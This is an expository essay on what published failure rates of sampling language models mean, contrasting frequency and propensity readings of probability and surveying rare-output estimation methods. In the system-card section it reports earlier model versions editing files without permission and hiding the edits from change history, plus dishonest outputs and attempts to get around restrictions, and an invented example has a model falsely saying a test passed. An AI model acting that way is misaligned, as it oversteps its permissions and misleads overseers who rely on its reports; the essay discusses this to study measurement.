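# What a Failure Probability Means for a Language Model That Samples Its Answers: Propensity and Frequency Readings

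## What does "fails once per million uses" leave unsaid?

A language model's failure rate is how often, or how readily, the model produces output that somebody counts as a failure, such as instructions for a weapon or a false report about its own work. Researchers estimate these rates by running a model many times. Developers also publish them, mostly in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. For some serious kinds of failure, the published rates are below one in ten thousand or even one in a million.

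A language model usually chooses its words by a random draw, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers, one acceptable and the other not. The draw comes from a computer program, though, so the model gives the same answer whenever the question, the program's starting number and the computation are all the same. "Fails once per million uses" doesn't specify whether the figure is how often the model fails over a long run of uses by many people or how strongly it tends to fail on one particular question. The two can differ by a factor of a million.

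### How the model draws an answer

The text that a user or another program sends to the model is the *prompt*. The model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of a vocabulary at between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Given the prompt and the answer so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

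P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, which the operator sets. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new scores for the next position. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1. Each token has a piece of the line as long as its probability, and the dart picks the token whose piece it hits. A low temperature lengthens the long pieces and shortens the short ones, while a high temperature makes their lengths more equal. *Greedy decoding* always picks the token with the longest piece. Operators also call it temperature 0 because sampling approaches this rule as the temperature T shrinks toward 0, although the formula is undefined at T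 = 0. A pseudo-random generator, an arithmetic procedure whose results look random, determines where each dart lands. The number that starts the generator, called the *seed*, fixes every draw that follows.

Changing the temperature, T, can greatly change how often a model fails, even without retraining. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the first position of an answer. One begins a refusal and has a score of 13.8, and the other begins a harmful answer and has a score of 0. At T = 1, the harmful token has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(13.8)), or about one in a million. Lowering T to 0.5 doubles the effect of the difference between the scores, so the probability falls to about 10^-12, or one in a trillion. Raising T to 2 halves the effect of the difference, so the probability rises to about 10^-3, or one in a thousand.

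Most operators also change the probabilities in another way before the draw. Each very unlikely token has a small probability, but there are so many of them that the total matters. In an illustration by Aboulalaâ, they together have 3% of the probability at each position, so an answer of 500 tokens almost certainly contains at least one. To avoid this, operators often use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95, and rescales what remains. In the example, the refusing token exceeds that threshold alone at all three temperatures, so nucleus sampling would discard the harmful token and reduce its probability from one in a million to exactly zero.

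A low temperature does not prevent failures in general. If the harmful token had the higher score, lowering the temperature would make the failure more likely, and greedy decoding would produce it every time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure rates for a small open model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, based on 100 outputs for each combination of prompt and temperature. The model failed in about 5.5% of outputs at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. This increase is small compared with the one in the two-token example, and most of the failures did not require an unlikely draw.

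Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) write in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing a temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used". This is the right view for failure rates, because a rate describes a model together with its settings. A figure of one per million is therefore incomplete without those settings.

### What counts as a use and as a failure

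A *use* is one run of the model on a prompt x with a seed s. If the model and its settings are fixed, x and s determine the output. A *judge*, either a person or a program, then decides whether the output is a failure. We define f(x, s) as 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. For a model that runs commands on a computer, x must include all of the model's input, including what other programs return during the run.

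A failure rate depends on the rule used to judge the outputs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies three rules to the same outputs. The strict rule counts only harmful answers, the medium rule adds answers where the model should have refused but didn't, and the broad rule adds gibberish as well. Each rule can only add failures to the one before, so the same outputs may give three different failure rates. A judge may also give different verdicts on the same output. Herbold and Lemmerich treat the reading of an output as a source of uncertainty separate from the wording of the prompt and the random draw, and they ask analysts to state which of these they hold fixed and which they vary. The notation f(x, s) assumes that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same output.

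The *per-prompt failure probability*, p(x), is the mean of f(x, s) over all seeds. If the seed is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and p(x) = 10^-6 means that about 4,300 of them lead to failure on that prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for nearly the same quantity, the probability that an output sampled for a given prompt shows a certain behavior.

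For any real prompt, p(x) has a definite value, but nobody can compute it exactly because that would require going through every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for a lower and an upper limit between which the probability must lie. Plain sampling does this badly because it gives a lower limit of zero when none of the sampled outputs is harmful, which is the usual outcome for a well-behaved model.

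The *average failure rate*, R, is the mean of p(x) over the prompts of a stated population of uses. Prompts that people send often weigh more:

R = sum over x of w(x) p(x)

where w(x) is the share of uses that have prompt x. Two different things go into this sum, namely what people ask and how the model's answers to each request vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) separates them in the same way and warns that tests which draw only one or a few outputs per prompt can miss the rare bad ones.

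An average failure rate depends on how the prompts are weighted, which is easy to overlook. The prompt stress-testing study gives equal weight to the failure rates of 90 prompts, based on 9,000 outputs per model. It then multiplies the average by the expected number of queries to forecast incidents in service. This forecast holds only if users ask the same kinds of things as the 90 prompts, in similar proportions.

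### Three deployments with the same rate

Consider three invented deployments. To keep the arithmetic simple, let users send every prompt equally often.

| Case | Share of prompts that can fail | p(x) on those prompts | p(x) on all other prompts | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | all | 10^-6 | (there are none) | 1 × 10^-6 = 10^-6 |
| Mixed | 1 in 1,000 | 10^-3 | 0 | 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6 |
| Concentrated | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 10^-6 × 1 = 10^-6 |

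All three fail once per million uses. We can picture the possible uses as cells in a grid, with a row for every prompt and a column for every seed. The *failure set* is the set of cells where the model fails, and it takes up the same fraction of the grid in all three cases. In the even case, the failing cells are scattered thinly over every row. In the concentrated case, they fill one row in a million and appear nowhere else.

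In the even case, every user runs the same tiny risk with every request. In the concentrated case, almost everybody is safe, but anyone who sends one of the bad prompts always gets a failure. An operator could find those prompts and block them, but a lower temperature would not help, because every possible answer to them is a failure. In the even case, there is no prompt to block, but a lower temperature might help a great deal, as it did in the example with two tokens.

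Counting failures does not distinguish the three cases. As long as prompts arrive independently and at random from the whole population, each new use has a 10^-6 probability of failing in every case, and the probability of seeing no failures in a million uses is about 37%. Distinguishing the cases requires looking at which prompts the failures came from and what the model does with those prompts on other occasions.

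### A rate from a system card

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview shows how much of this a stated rate can leave open. It describes rare cases in which earlier versions of the model broke a rule, apparently knowingly, and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took further steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and no clear cases in the final version of the model.

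The figure counts only the failures that a monitoring program detected. This matters more for cover-ups than for most failures, because monitoring tends to miss successful cover-ups. The figure is also an upper limit ("below" one in a million), not an estimate, and it pools several earlier versions of the model, which may have behaved differently.

The unit is a transcript, the record of a working session, which can contain many outputs. In the same system card, Anthropic also reports rates per completion, or single output. Clearly dishonest behavior appeared in less than 0.0002% of completions, or two per million, and attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01%. For the concealed rule-breaking itself, Anthropic also gives a looser limit of under 0.001% of "interactions". Converting between these figures requires knowing how long the sessions are. If sessions averaged 50 completions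 and each bad session contained one bad completion, one failure per million transcripts would be one per 50 million completions.

Later documents also measure rates per completion. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported the same upper limit for cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls. Two models under the same limit may still have quite different rates.

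Anthropic acknowledges in the card that the rate of cover-ups may be higher in other deployments, for example where the opportunity for one is more obvious. The formula for R shows how the rate can change with the population of uses. In the mixed case, if the share of dangerous prompts grows from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, R rises tenfold, to 10^-5, even though p(x) stays the same for every prompt.

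The figure doesn't show how the failures are distributed across sessions. According to the card, the more common attempts to get around restrictions occurred mostly when the model lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. This is some evidence against the even case, at least for that behavior. But it is unknown whether a second run of one of those sessions, with a fresh seed, would have gone wrong again, so we can't tell whether the failures follow something like the mixed case or something like the concentrated one.

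### Two readings

On the *frequency reading*, the rate is the share of failures in a stated sequence of uses, usually a long or unlimited one. On the *propensity reading*, the rate measures the tendency of the whole setup (the model, its settings and its prompt) to produce failure. Both readings come from an older philosophical dispute over what a probability is. The frequency reading fits R most easily and the propensity reading fits p(x), but one can also count failures over many seeds on a single prompt, or speak of the tendency of a whole deployment. It is also debatable whether a program whose seed fixes its output can have a tendency to fail.

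The choice between the readings begins to matter in practice after a single failure. Suppose an operator relies on a rate of one failure per million uses, then finds one failed answer and knows which prompt produced it. One failure is about what a million uses should produce, so the operator has no reason to give up the figure. But the operator must also decide what to do about the next person who sends that prompt. The rate is not enough to decide this, because the prompt's own failure probability might be 10^-6, 10^-3 or 1, all of which are consistent with the rate. The open question is what the one failure shows about that prompt, and whether the answer depends on the reading.

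## What does the rate mean as a frequency over uses?

On the frequency reading, "fails once per million uses" describes a series of uses and implies nothing about any one of them. The English logician John Venn developed this view in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), defining a probability as the proportion of cases in a long series that have some feature. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises replaced the proportion with a limit, the value that the proportion approaches as the series continues without end. Von Mises's version is the strictest of the three, and it shows how much an operator has to assume about users before a failure rate has an exact meaning.

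### Von Mises's collective

In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises confined probability theory to repeated events and large populations, such as games of chance or deaths among 40-year-old men. He refused to apply it to whether Napoleon existed, because that question doesn't belong to any series of similar observations. His basic notion is the *collective*, an unlimited sequence of results that meets two conditions. For a language model, we can write the results as 1 for each use that fails and 0 for each that doesn't.

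The first condition is that the share of 1s, k(n)/n, approaches a fixed number as n grows, where k(n) is the number of failures among the first n uses. Von Mises called this number the probability of failure within that collective.

The other condition excludes regular patterns. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the share of 1s approaches 1/2, but a gambler who bets on 1 at only the even places wins every time. Von Mises introduced the *place selection*, a rule that keeps or discards the nth result based on n and the earlier results, without using the nth result. In a collective, the share of 1s must approach the same limit in every infinite subsequence that such a rule picks out. Broad (1937) called this condition "Randomness". *Roots of Randomness* describes the two conditions together as regularity of the whole sequence combined with local irregularity. Von Mises's evidence for the second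 condition was that gamblers have never found a system that works.

Much of ordinary probability arithmetic depends on randomness. If a 1 has probability p, two 1s in a row should have probability p^2, and von Mises needed his second condition to derive this. In the alternating sequence, p^2 is 1/4, but two 1s never occur in a row. Likewise, an operator who calculates the 37% probability of seeing no failures in a million uses relies on the randomness of the sequence as well as on the rate.

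Taken literally, the second condition is too strong. For any sequence of 0s and 1s, some mathematical rule picks out exactly the places where the 1s are, even if nobody could discover it. Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland removed the difficulty by fixing the permitted rules in advance. If those rules fit on a list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then for any desired limit there are sequences that have that limit and keep it under every rule on the list. Every rule that a person could write down fits on such a list, so the restriction is minor.

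### A finite log and an unlimited series

A real log of uses is finite. Suppose it records 3 failures in 2 million uses. *Finite frequentism* identifies the probability of failure with that share, 1.5 per million. The probability is then easy to find, but it changes with every new use. A short log also can't yield a small rate other than zero. If a developer withdraws a model after 400,000 uses, its failure rate is either zero or at least 2.5 per million. On this view, its failure probability could not have been one per million, whatever the model and its users were like.

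*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek, a critic of both kinds of frequentism, who called the finite version "good methodology, bad analysis". He meant that counting is a good way to estimate a probability, but the count is not the probability. One of his arguments is that a share of finitely many cases is always a fraction of whole numbers, whereas the probability calculus also allows irrational values. This matters little for failure rates, since no operator needs an irrational one. The example of the withdrawn model is a more serious problem for the finite version, because it concerns the small rates that developers publish.

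*Hypothetical frequentism* instead identifies the probability with the limit that the share of failures would approach if the uses continued forever. If prompts arrive independently in the proportions w(x) and each use gets a fresh random seed, this share approaches the average failure rate, R. The frequentist can treat the per-prompt failure probability, p(x), in the same way, as the limit that the share of failures would approach if prompt x were run forever with fresh seeds.

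The frequency reading relies less on an infinite series here than it does for coins or deaths. A model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, and a seed has a fixed number of bits, so the grid of prompts and seeds is finite and p(x) is an exact fraction of the cells in one row. Only the weights w(x) still depend on a series of uses, because they describe how often people send each prompt.

### When users repeat themselves

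Users don't draw their prompts at random, and many ask again after a bad answer. Suppose that everyone who gets a failure immediately resends the same prompt, only once and with a fresh seed, and that prompts otherwise arrive independently. A rule that keeps a use only if the previous use failed and the one before that didn't will then select only repeated prompts. The rule depends only on earlier results, so it is a proper place selection.

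In the even case, where every prompt has a failure probability of 10^-6, the selected uses fail once per million, like the rest. In the mixed case, they fail once per thousand. In the concentrated case, they all fail, although the rate over all uses is about two per million because the repeats have doubled it. The share of failures has a limit in all three cases, but in the mixed and concentrated cases the sequence isn't random in von Mises's sense.

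Those two deployments therefore have no failure probability on von Mises's definition. As Fetzer (1974) explains in *Statistical Probabilities*, Reichenbach accepted probability sequences that lack the required irregularity, while von Mises reserved the term for random ones. Reichenbach's version is enough for an operator who only wants to know how many failures to expect in a year, but calculating the probability of a week without failures requires something closer to von Mises's. One remedy is to count conversations instead of single uses, so that a prompt and its repeat fall into the same unit. If the conversations are independent, they can form a collective even when the single uses don't.

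The topics people ask about also change over time. Suppose a deployment has hundreds of millions of uses every month. In one month out of ten, a news event prompts many risky questions, and the model fails 9.1 times per million uses. In the other months, it fails 0.1 times per million. The average is still one per million. But a rule that keeps a use only when the previous million uses included at least five failures selects almost only uses from the bad months, where the rate is about nine times the average. For a million uses from a month chosen at random, the probability of no failures is about 81%, not the 37% that the usual forecast gives, because the failure rate is low in most months.

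If usage keeps changing over longer and longer periods, the share of failures may not even have a limit. For example, if periods with failure rates of zero and two per million alternate, and each contains ten times as many uses as the one before, the overall share swings between about 0.2 and 1.8 per million forever. No real deployment lasts long enough to behave like this, but the example shows how the first condition can fail. Whether the share settles depends on what people ask over time, which the developer can't learn by studying the model.

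### One use, several rates

When a parent asks a model how much of a certain medicine to give a child, that use belongs to several classes at once, and each class may have its own failure rate. The figures below are invented.

| Class that contains the use | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| All uses of the model | 1 |
| Medical questions | 20 |
| This exact prompt, with any seed | 1,000 |
| This exact prompt, with this seed | 0 or 1,000,000 |

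A frequentist can give any of the four figures as the probability that this answer would be a failure, provided they name the class used for that figure. Philosophers call the choice between such classes the *reference class problem*. Von Mises held that a single event has no probability by itself, and that the same event may have different probabilities as a member of different collectives.

He made the point with death rates. We can narrow a man's class by age, then by whether he smokes, then by his medical history, and there is no natural place to stop before he is the only member left. Language models are easier in this respect because the operator can run the same prompt again with fresh seeds, making the class "this exact prompt" as large as needed. A frequentist can therefore assign a probability to failure on one prompt, but not to failure on a single occasion. Karl Popper's loaded-die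 objection, which led him to the propensity theory, concerns such single occasions.

Frequentists have proposed rules for choosing a class. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the parent's question, this might be uses with that exact prompt if the operator has run it many thousands of times, and medical questions otherwise. The answer then depends on which tests have been run. Wesley Salmon, a later frequentist, preferred the broadest class that no relevant feature divides into parts with different rates. If the prompt is the only feature considered, the class of all uses meets Salmon's condition in the even case but not in the mixed and concentrated cases, where knowing the prompt changes the rate.

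In practice, the decision being made often determines which uses to count. A company that insures the whole deployment needs the rate over all uses, and a hospital needs the rate over the questions its staff ask. The parent has reason to care about the rate for the narrowest class of uses that has a trustworthy figure. These rates don't conflict as long as nobody mistakes one for another.

### Objections to the unlimited series

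In a 2009 paper, Hájek gave fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism. A central one is that probabilities should not depend on what would happen in an endless experiment that nobody will perform. We can imagine further tosses of a coin under the same conditions, but an endless deployment is harder to imagine, because the users would eventually be different people who speak differently and ask about things that don't yet exist. There is probably no fact about how often today's model would fail them.

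Another problem is that the limit depends on the order of the results. Suppose every millionth use in an infinite sequence fails. The sequence contains infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes, so we can rearrange it to alternate between them, and the same uses then have a limiting failure rate of 1/2 instead of one in a million. A frequentist can reply that time provides a natural order, but a large service handles many uses at once, and the order in which they finish is partly accidental. Ordinary orderings all give the same limit, but the frequentist then has to say which orderings count as ordinary.

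In the even case, it is also logically possible that every future seed misses the failing cells. The share of failures would then stay at zero, even though the model fails on some seeds for every prompt. Mathematicians usually answer that such sequences have probability zero. Von Mises objected that "probability zero" has meaning only once someone has chosen a way of measuring sets of sequences, and different choices give different answers. A definition of probability that relied on such a choice would be circular, so he made the existence of the limit a basic assumption instead.

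This avoids the circle but leaves the limit unexplained. Fetzer argues that the frequency theory offers no structural property of the world to account for a hypothetical limit. Language models do have a candidate for such a property, since the model's scores, the temperature and the random draw explain why a prompt fails at the rate it does. But these are features of the setup, which is where the propensity theory locates probability.

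Von Mises answered complaints about infinity by pointing out that nobody objects to infinite lines in geometry, although every straight line we meet is finite. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* defends the frequency theory against Hájek in a similar way, by treating an unlimited series as an approximation to a long finite one. On this reading, an operator who gives a rate of 10^-6 means that the share of failures in a long log will be close to 10^-6. This is surely what most operators mean, and it weakens the objection about endless experiments, but it leaves "close" unexplained. No finite log strictly contradicts a claim about a limit, so we need a further rule to decide when a log counts against the stated rate.

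### Greedy decoding and older software

The frequency reading is at its best when the model uses greedy decoding. The seed then has no effect, so each prompt always fails or never fails, and every p(x) is 0 or 1. The even and mixed cases can't occur. The formula for R reduces to

R = sum of w(x) over the prompts that fail

which is the share of uses that have a bad prompt. The model contributes the list of bad prompts, and the users contribute the frequencies. We don't need to decide what it means for a model to have a one-in-a-million tendency to fail on a prompt, because no prompt has an intermediate probability.

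Software engineers dealt with this situation long before language models. An ordinary program with a fault fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault. To give such a program a failure rate, engineers use an *operational profile*, a list of the kinds of input it will receive and the share of uses each kind makes up. The same program can have different failure rates under different profiles. Suppose a program mishandles only 29 February. If users enter the birth dates of a whole population, it fails roughly once in 1,461 entries, since four years normally contain 1,461 days. If they enter only the birth dates of children born in 2025, it never fails.

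Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini defended this way of talking in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A fault is a fixed feature of a program, but nobody knows when an input that triggers it will arrive, so it makes sense to describe the failures with probabilities. But they doubted that testing could establish the extremely low rates that some safety-critical systems require. A requirement of one failure per billion hours, for example, allows one failure in about 114,000 years.

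In his 1995 paper *The Failure Rate of Software: Does It Exist?*, Nozer Singpurwalla challenged the idea that a program's failure rate is a physical property that testers can measure. He was a Bayesian statistician, for whom a probability expresses somebody's uncertainty. In his view, a program either mishandles a given input or doesn't, and the probability comes from our ignorance of its faults and of the inputs to come.

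The two positions agree that the program itself behaves the same way every time, but they disagree about the status of the operational profile. When a log covers many past uses and users' habits are stable, the profile can be taken from the log, and two people with different opinions can still calculate the same rate. Before release there is no such log, so the profile is a forecast, and people with different expectations about users can reasonably reach different rates for the same program. A failure rate that a developer publishes on the day it releases a language model is partly such a forecast.

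### Estimating a rare output over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought this problem to language models. Researchers in computer vision had studied a similar one before. Wu and Hilton fix a probability distribution D over prompts and a model M that uses greedy decoding. They ask for the probability that the model's next token is a particular token t:

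P(M(x) = t), where x comes from D

The prompt x determines M(x), so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. The probability is therefore a frequency over prompts, as in the software case.

The two researchers needed to know the true probabilities to test any method, which limited them to small models. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of artificial prompts. For example, one distribution produces random English words, and another produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts (2^32) and recorded how often each token came out. They then usually picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and tried to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling usually gives an estimate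 of zero.

*Importance sampling* avoids this problem by choosing prompts that are more likely to produce the token, then correcting for the choice. Suppose the prompts that produce the token have a total probability of 10^-8 under D. If we make each of them a million times more likely, a sample of 1,000 prompts should contain about 10 of them. We count each one as a millionth of a hit, which gives 10 × 10^-6 / 1,000 = 10^-8, matching the true probability. Wu and Hilton tested two versions. One adjusts the probability of each token in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that produce the token only together.

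Their other approach, *activation extrapolation*, takes the numbers that the model computes internally on ordinary prompts and extrapolates to rare values, without searching for a prompt that triggers the token. The more successful version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each set of internal numbers into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It gives correct results only if the two parts are independent, which in practice they are not.

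Wu and Hilton scored each estimate b of a true probability a with the formula a/b - ln(a/b) - 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The average scores over the eight distributions were as follows (lower is better).

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
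| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average, and the random walk was clearly better on the largest model. But none of the methods was accurate by ordinary standards. A score of about 1.5 is slightly worse than that of an estimate ten times too high.

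A method that searches for bad prompts also has a weakness in principle, because it can be possible to estimate how often a failure occurs even when nobody can produce a single case of it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. This is one reason they remain interested in extrapolation despite its worse scores.

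Wu and Hilton specify D exactly, so the reference class is clear, but it contains no real uses. Apart from some fixed text, each token in their prompts is independent of the others, and the "failure" is a single token that an operator could easily filter out. Their work is still motivated by deployment, because prompts that are rare under one distribution may become common under another, especially when an attacker chooses them. They suggest testing a model on a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any prompt it might receive in deployment. A failure rate over such a distribution would not predict how often users see the failure, but a rate of exactly zero would rule it out for all of them.

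The scoring itself turned out to need repair. The formula has no value when b is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities before scoring them, although they checked each token with an adjustment fitted to the others. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true probabilities in a real application. They propose a different penalty:

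penalty(a, b) = integral from a to b of (t - a)/(t + e)^c dt

The small constant e keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent c determines whether underestimates or overestimates get the larger penalty. At c = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high, and larger values of c increase the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With c = 2 and e = 0, the integral equals Wu and Hilton's formula.

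The choice of c can reverse the ranking of methods. Parulekar and Liu tested their own new method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and samples the model's internal numbers at each step. With roughly equal penalties, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, so it beat the new method when underestimates were penalized more heavily. An auditor should therefore choose between the two based on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

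Even the "true" probabilities in these tests are finite frequencies. Parulekar and Liu point out that 4.3 billion prompts should produce a token of probability 10^-9 only about four times, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. They find this error small compared with the methods' own errors, but it does affect scores for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also contrast their problem with the one in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where the prompt stays fixed and the model draws its answers at random. The task there is to estimate p(x) for one prompt, not a frequency over prompts.

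## What does the rate mean as a propensity of the model?

On the propensity reading, a failure probability measures how strongly some arrangement tends to produce failures. The philosopher Karl Popper introduced this reading after many years as a frequentist. In 1934, he had defended a version of von Mises's frequency theory in the book that became *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. In the early 1950s, largely because of problems in quantum physics, he began to develop a theory that would also cover single events, which he published in two articles in 1957 and 1959. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, presented the theory in detail and criticized the frequency view. He had written most of that book by 1956.

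He called the tendency a *propensity*, an old word for a natural inclination. *Propensity representations of probability* quotes a question from 1660 about why some plants have a propensity to send out roots. People who evaluate AI systems now also use the word for what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

### The loaded die

Popper's 1959 article contains the argument that led him away from the frequency reading. Suppose a die is loaded so that the probability of a six is 1/4. Somebody makes a very long run of throws with it, but uses a fair die for two or three of them. The share of sixes in the run is 1/4, because a few throws make no difference. But the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is 1/6.

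A frequentist can answer that the fair throws belong to a different sequence, one that contains only throws of the fair die. But if there are only three fair throws, the share of sixes among them cannot be 1/6. The frequentist therefore has to imagine more fair throws, and can only describe them as throws that somebody would make with the same die in the same way. The physical conditions then determine which sequence counts. Popper concluded that the probability belongs to these *generating conditions*, so a throw can have a probability even if nobody ever repeats it.

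Von Mises could have rejected this argument, since he denied that a single throw has a probability. The argument only works for people who already believe that each fair throw in the run has its own probability of 1/6. Most people do believe this, and it is just as natural to believe that each answer a language model samples has its own probability of failure.

Suppose a log records a million uses of a model, nearly all of them requests about dangerous chemicals, and the model fails on 1% of the uses. Three of the uses are requests for a pancake recipe, for which the per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is one in a billion. The people who asked for the recipe faced that risk rather than a 1% risk. Their prompt would have the same p(x) in a log full of recipes, because p(x) depends only on the model, its settings and the prompt.

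The reverse situation is more dangerous. If three people send a prompt with p(x) = 10^-2 to a service that otherwise receives only recipe requests, each of them runs a 1% risk of failure, even though the logged failure rate may be one per million uses or lower.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to Popper's view half a century earlier. In his 1910 *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, he rejected his own earlier definition of probability as the number of times an event occurs divided by the number of occasions for it. He called that definition "manifestly wrong" because nobody can say how often a given die will be thrown. Its owner might throw it once and then dissolve it in nitric acid. Peirce decided that the probability must be the ratio there *would be* in an endless run of throws. He called this property of the die a "would-be" and compared it to a person's habit.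 He added that an endless series of acts is not itself a habit or a would-be. In the same way, a model that its developer deletes after a single use could still have had a failure probability of one in a million on that use.

### Long-run and single-case propensities

Popper's work describes a propensity both as an arrangement's tendency to produce a certain share of results over many repetitions and as its tendency to produce a particular result on one occasion. Fetzer (1970), in *Dispositional Probabilities*, separated the two and called them the long-run and single-case concepts. The two concepts lead to different views of what has the tendency when a language model fails.

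Gillies (2000), in *Varieties of propensity*, defends a long-run theory close to the one Popper first proposed. On this theory, a set of repeatable conditions has a propensity to produce certain frequencies in a long series of repetitions. For a language model, the conditions could be the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the temperature, the program that draws the tokens and the prompt. The seed is not one of these conditions, because each repetition uses a new one. Broader conditions, such as "this model with any medical question", could have a different propensity, so the long-run theory still has some of the frequentist's difficulty in choosing a reference class.

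Popper, in his later work, and David Miller, who had worked with him, held a single-case theory. In Miller's version, a propensity is a tendency of the whole world, in its state at a given time, to develop in a certain way. For a language model, the arrangement would then include everything about the situation when the user sends the prompt, including the state of the server and its pseudo-random generator. It is doubtful whether any probabilities other than 0 and 1 remain, since the generator's state determines what the model will answer.

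Fetzer also defends single-case propensities, but he includes in the arrangement only the conditions that are relevant to the result. These include the model's weights and the prompt but not the color of the server, and they include the user's name only if it is part of the input. Fetzer's arrangement is much smaller than Miller's, but it raises the same doubt because the seed affects the result.

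Gillies prefers the long-run theory mainly because we can test it. Suárez, in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, explains the difference with a coin. If the coin has a single-case propensity of 1/2 to land heads, any series of heads and tails is possible, so no series can conclusively refute the claim. A long-run theorist takes the claim to be about the share of heads in a long series, and so counts a share far from 1/2 as a refutation. Gillies adopts a rule for deciding when the share is far enough from 1/2 to refute the claim.

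For a prompt with a claimed p(x) of 10^-3, we expect 10 failures in 10,000 runs. A tester might decide in advance to reject the claim if there are fewer than 4 failures or more than 17, a result that has a probability of only about 2.5% if the claim is true. The thresholds are conventional, but they make the claim testable. For p(x) = 10^-6, the same test would need 10 million runs, so the length required of a "long" series depends on the probability being tested.

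Suárez considers the long-run theory unstable. He argues that if the physical arrangement determines which sequence matters, there is no reason to attribute the propensity to a sequence at all. He would attribute it to the arrangement alone and regard probabilities as something the propensity gives rise to. However, the long-run theory has a practical advantage for measuring failure rates, because it fits our definition of p(x), in which the prompt stays the same while the seed changes from run to run.

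### Calculating a tendency from the weights

Anyone who has a language model's weights can compute the probability of a given answer without sampling it, because the probabilities are already part of the calculation that produces the answer. The owner of a die usually learns its probabilities by throwing it. They could measure its shape and mass instead, but turning those measurements into a probability would take a difficult physical calculation.

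Let the answer y consist of the tokens y_1, y_2, ..., y_n, where the last one marks the end. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities that the model computes along the way:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × ... × P(y_n | x, y_1, ..., y_(n-1))

Suppose a user asks whether a software test passed, and it did not. One false answer is "The test passed". The following calculation uses invented probabilities for the tokens.

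| Token | Probability given everything before it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| test | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| passed | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| (end of answer) | 0.9 | 0.00036 |

The model gives this false answer with a probability of 0.00036. If "It passed" is another possible answer and has a probability of 0.00018, the two together have a probability of 0.00054. The failure probability for the prompt is the sum over all failing answers:

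p(x) = sum of P(y | x) over every answer y that the judge counts as a failure

Therefore, p(x) is at least 0.00054, or about one in 1,850, even if we never find another false answer. The formula assumes that the operator uses the token probabilities that apply when the program draws, after any adjustment for temperature or nucleus sampling, and that the draws follow these probabilities exactly.

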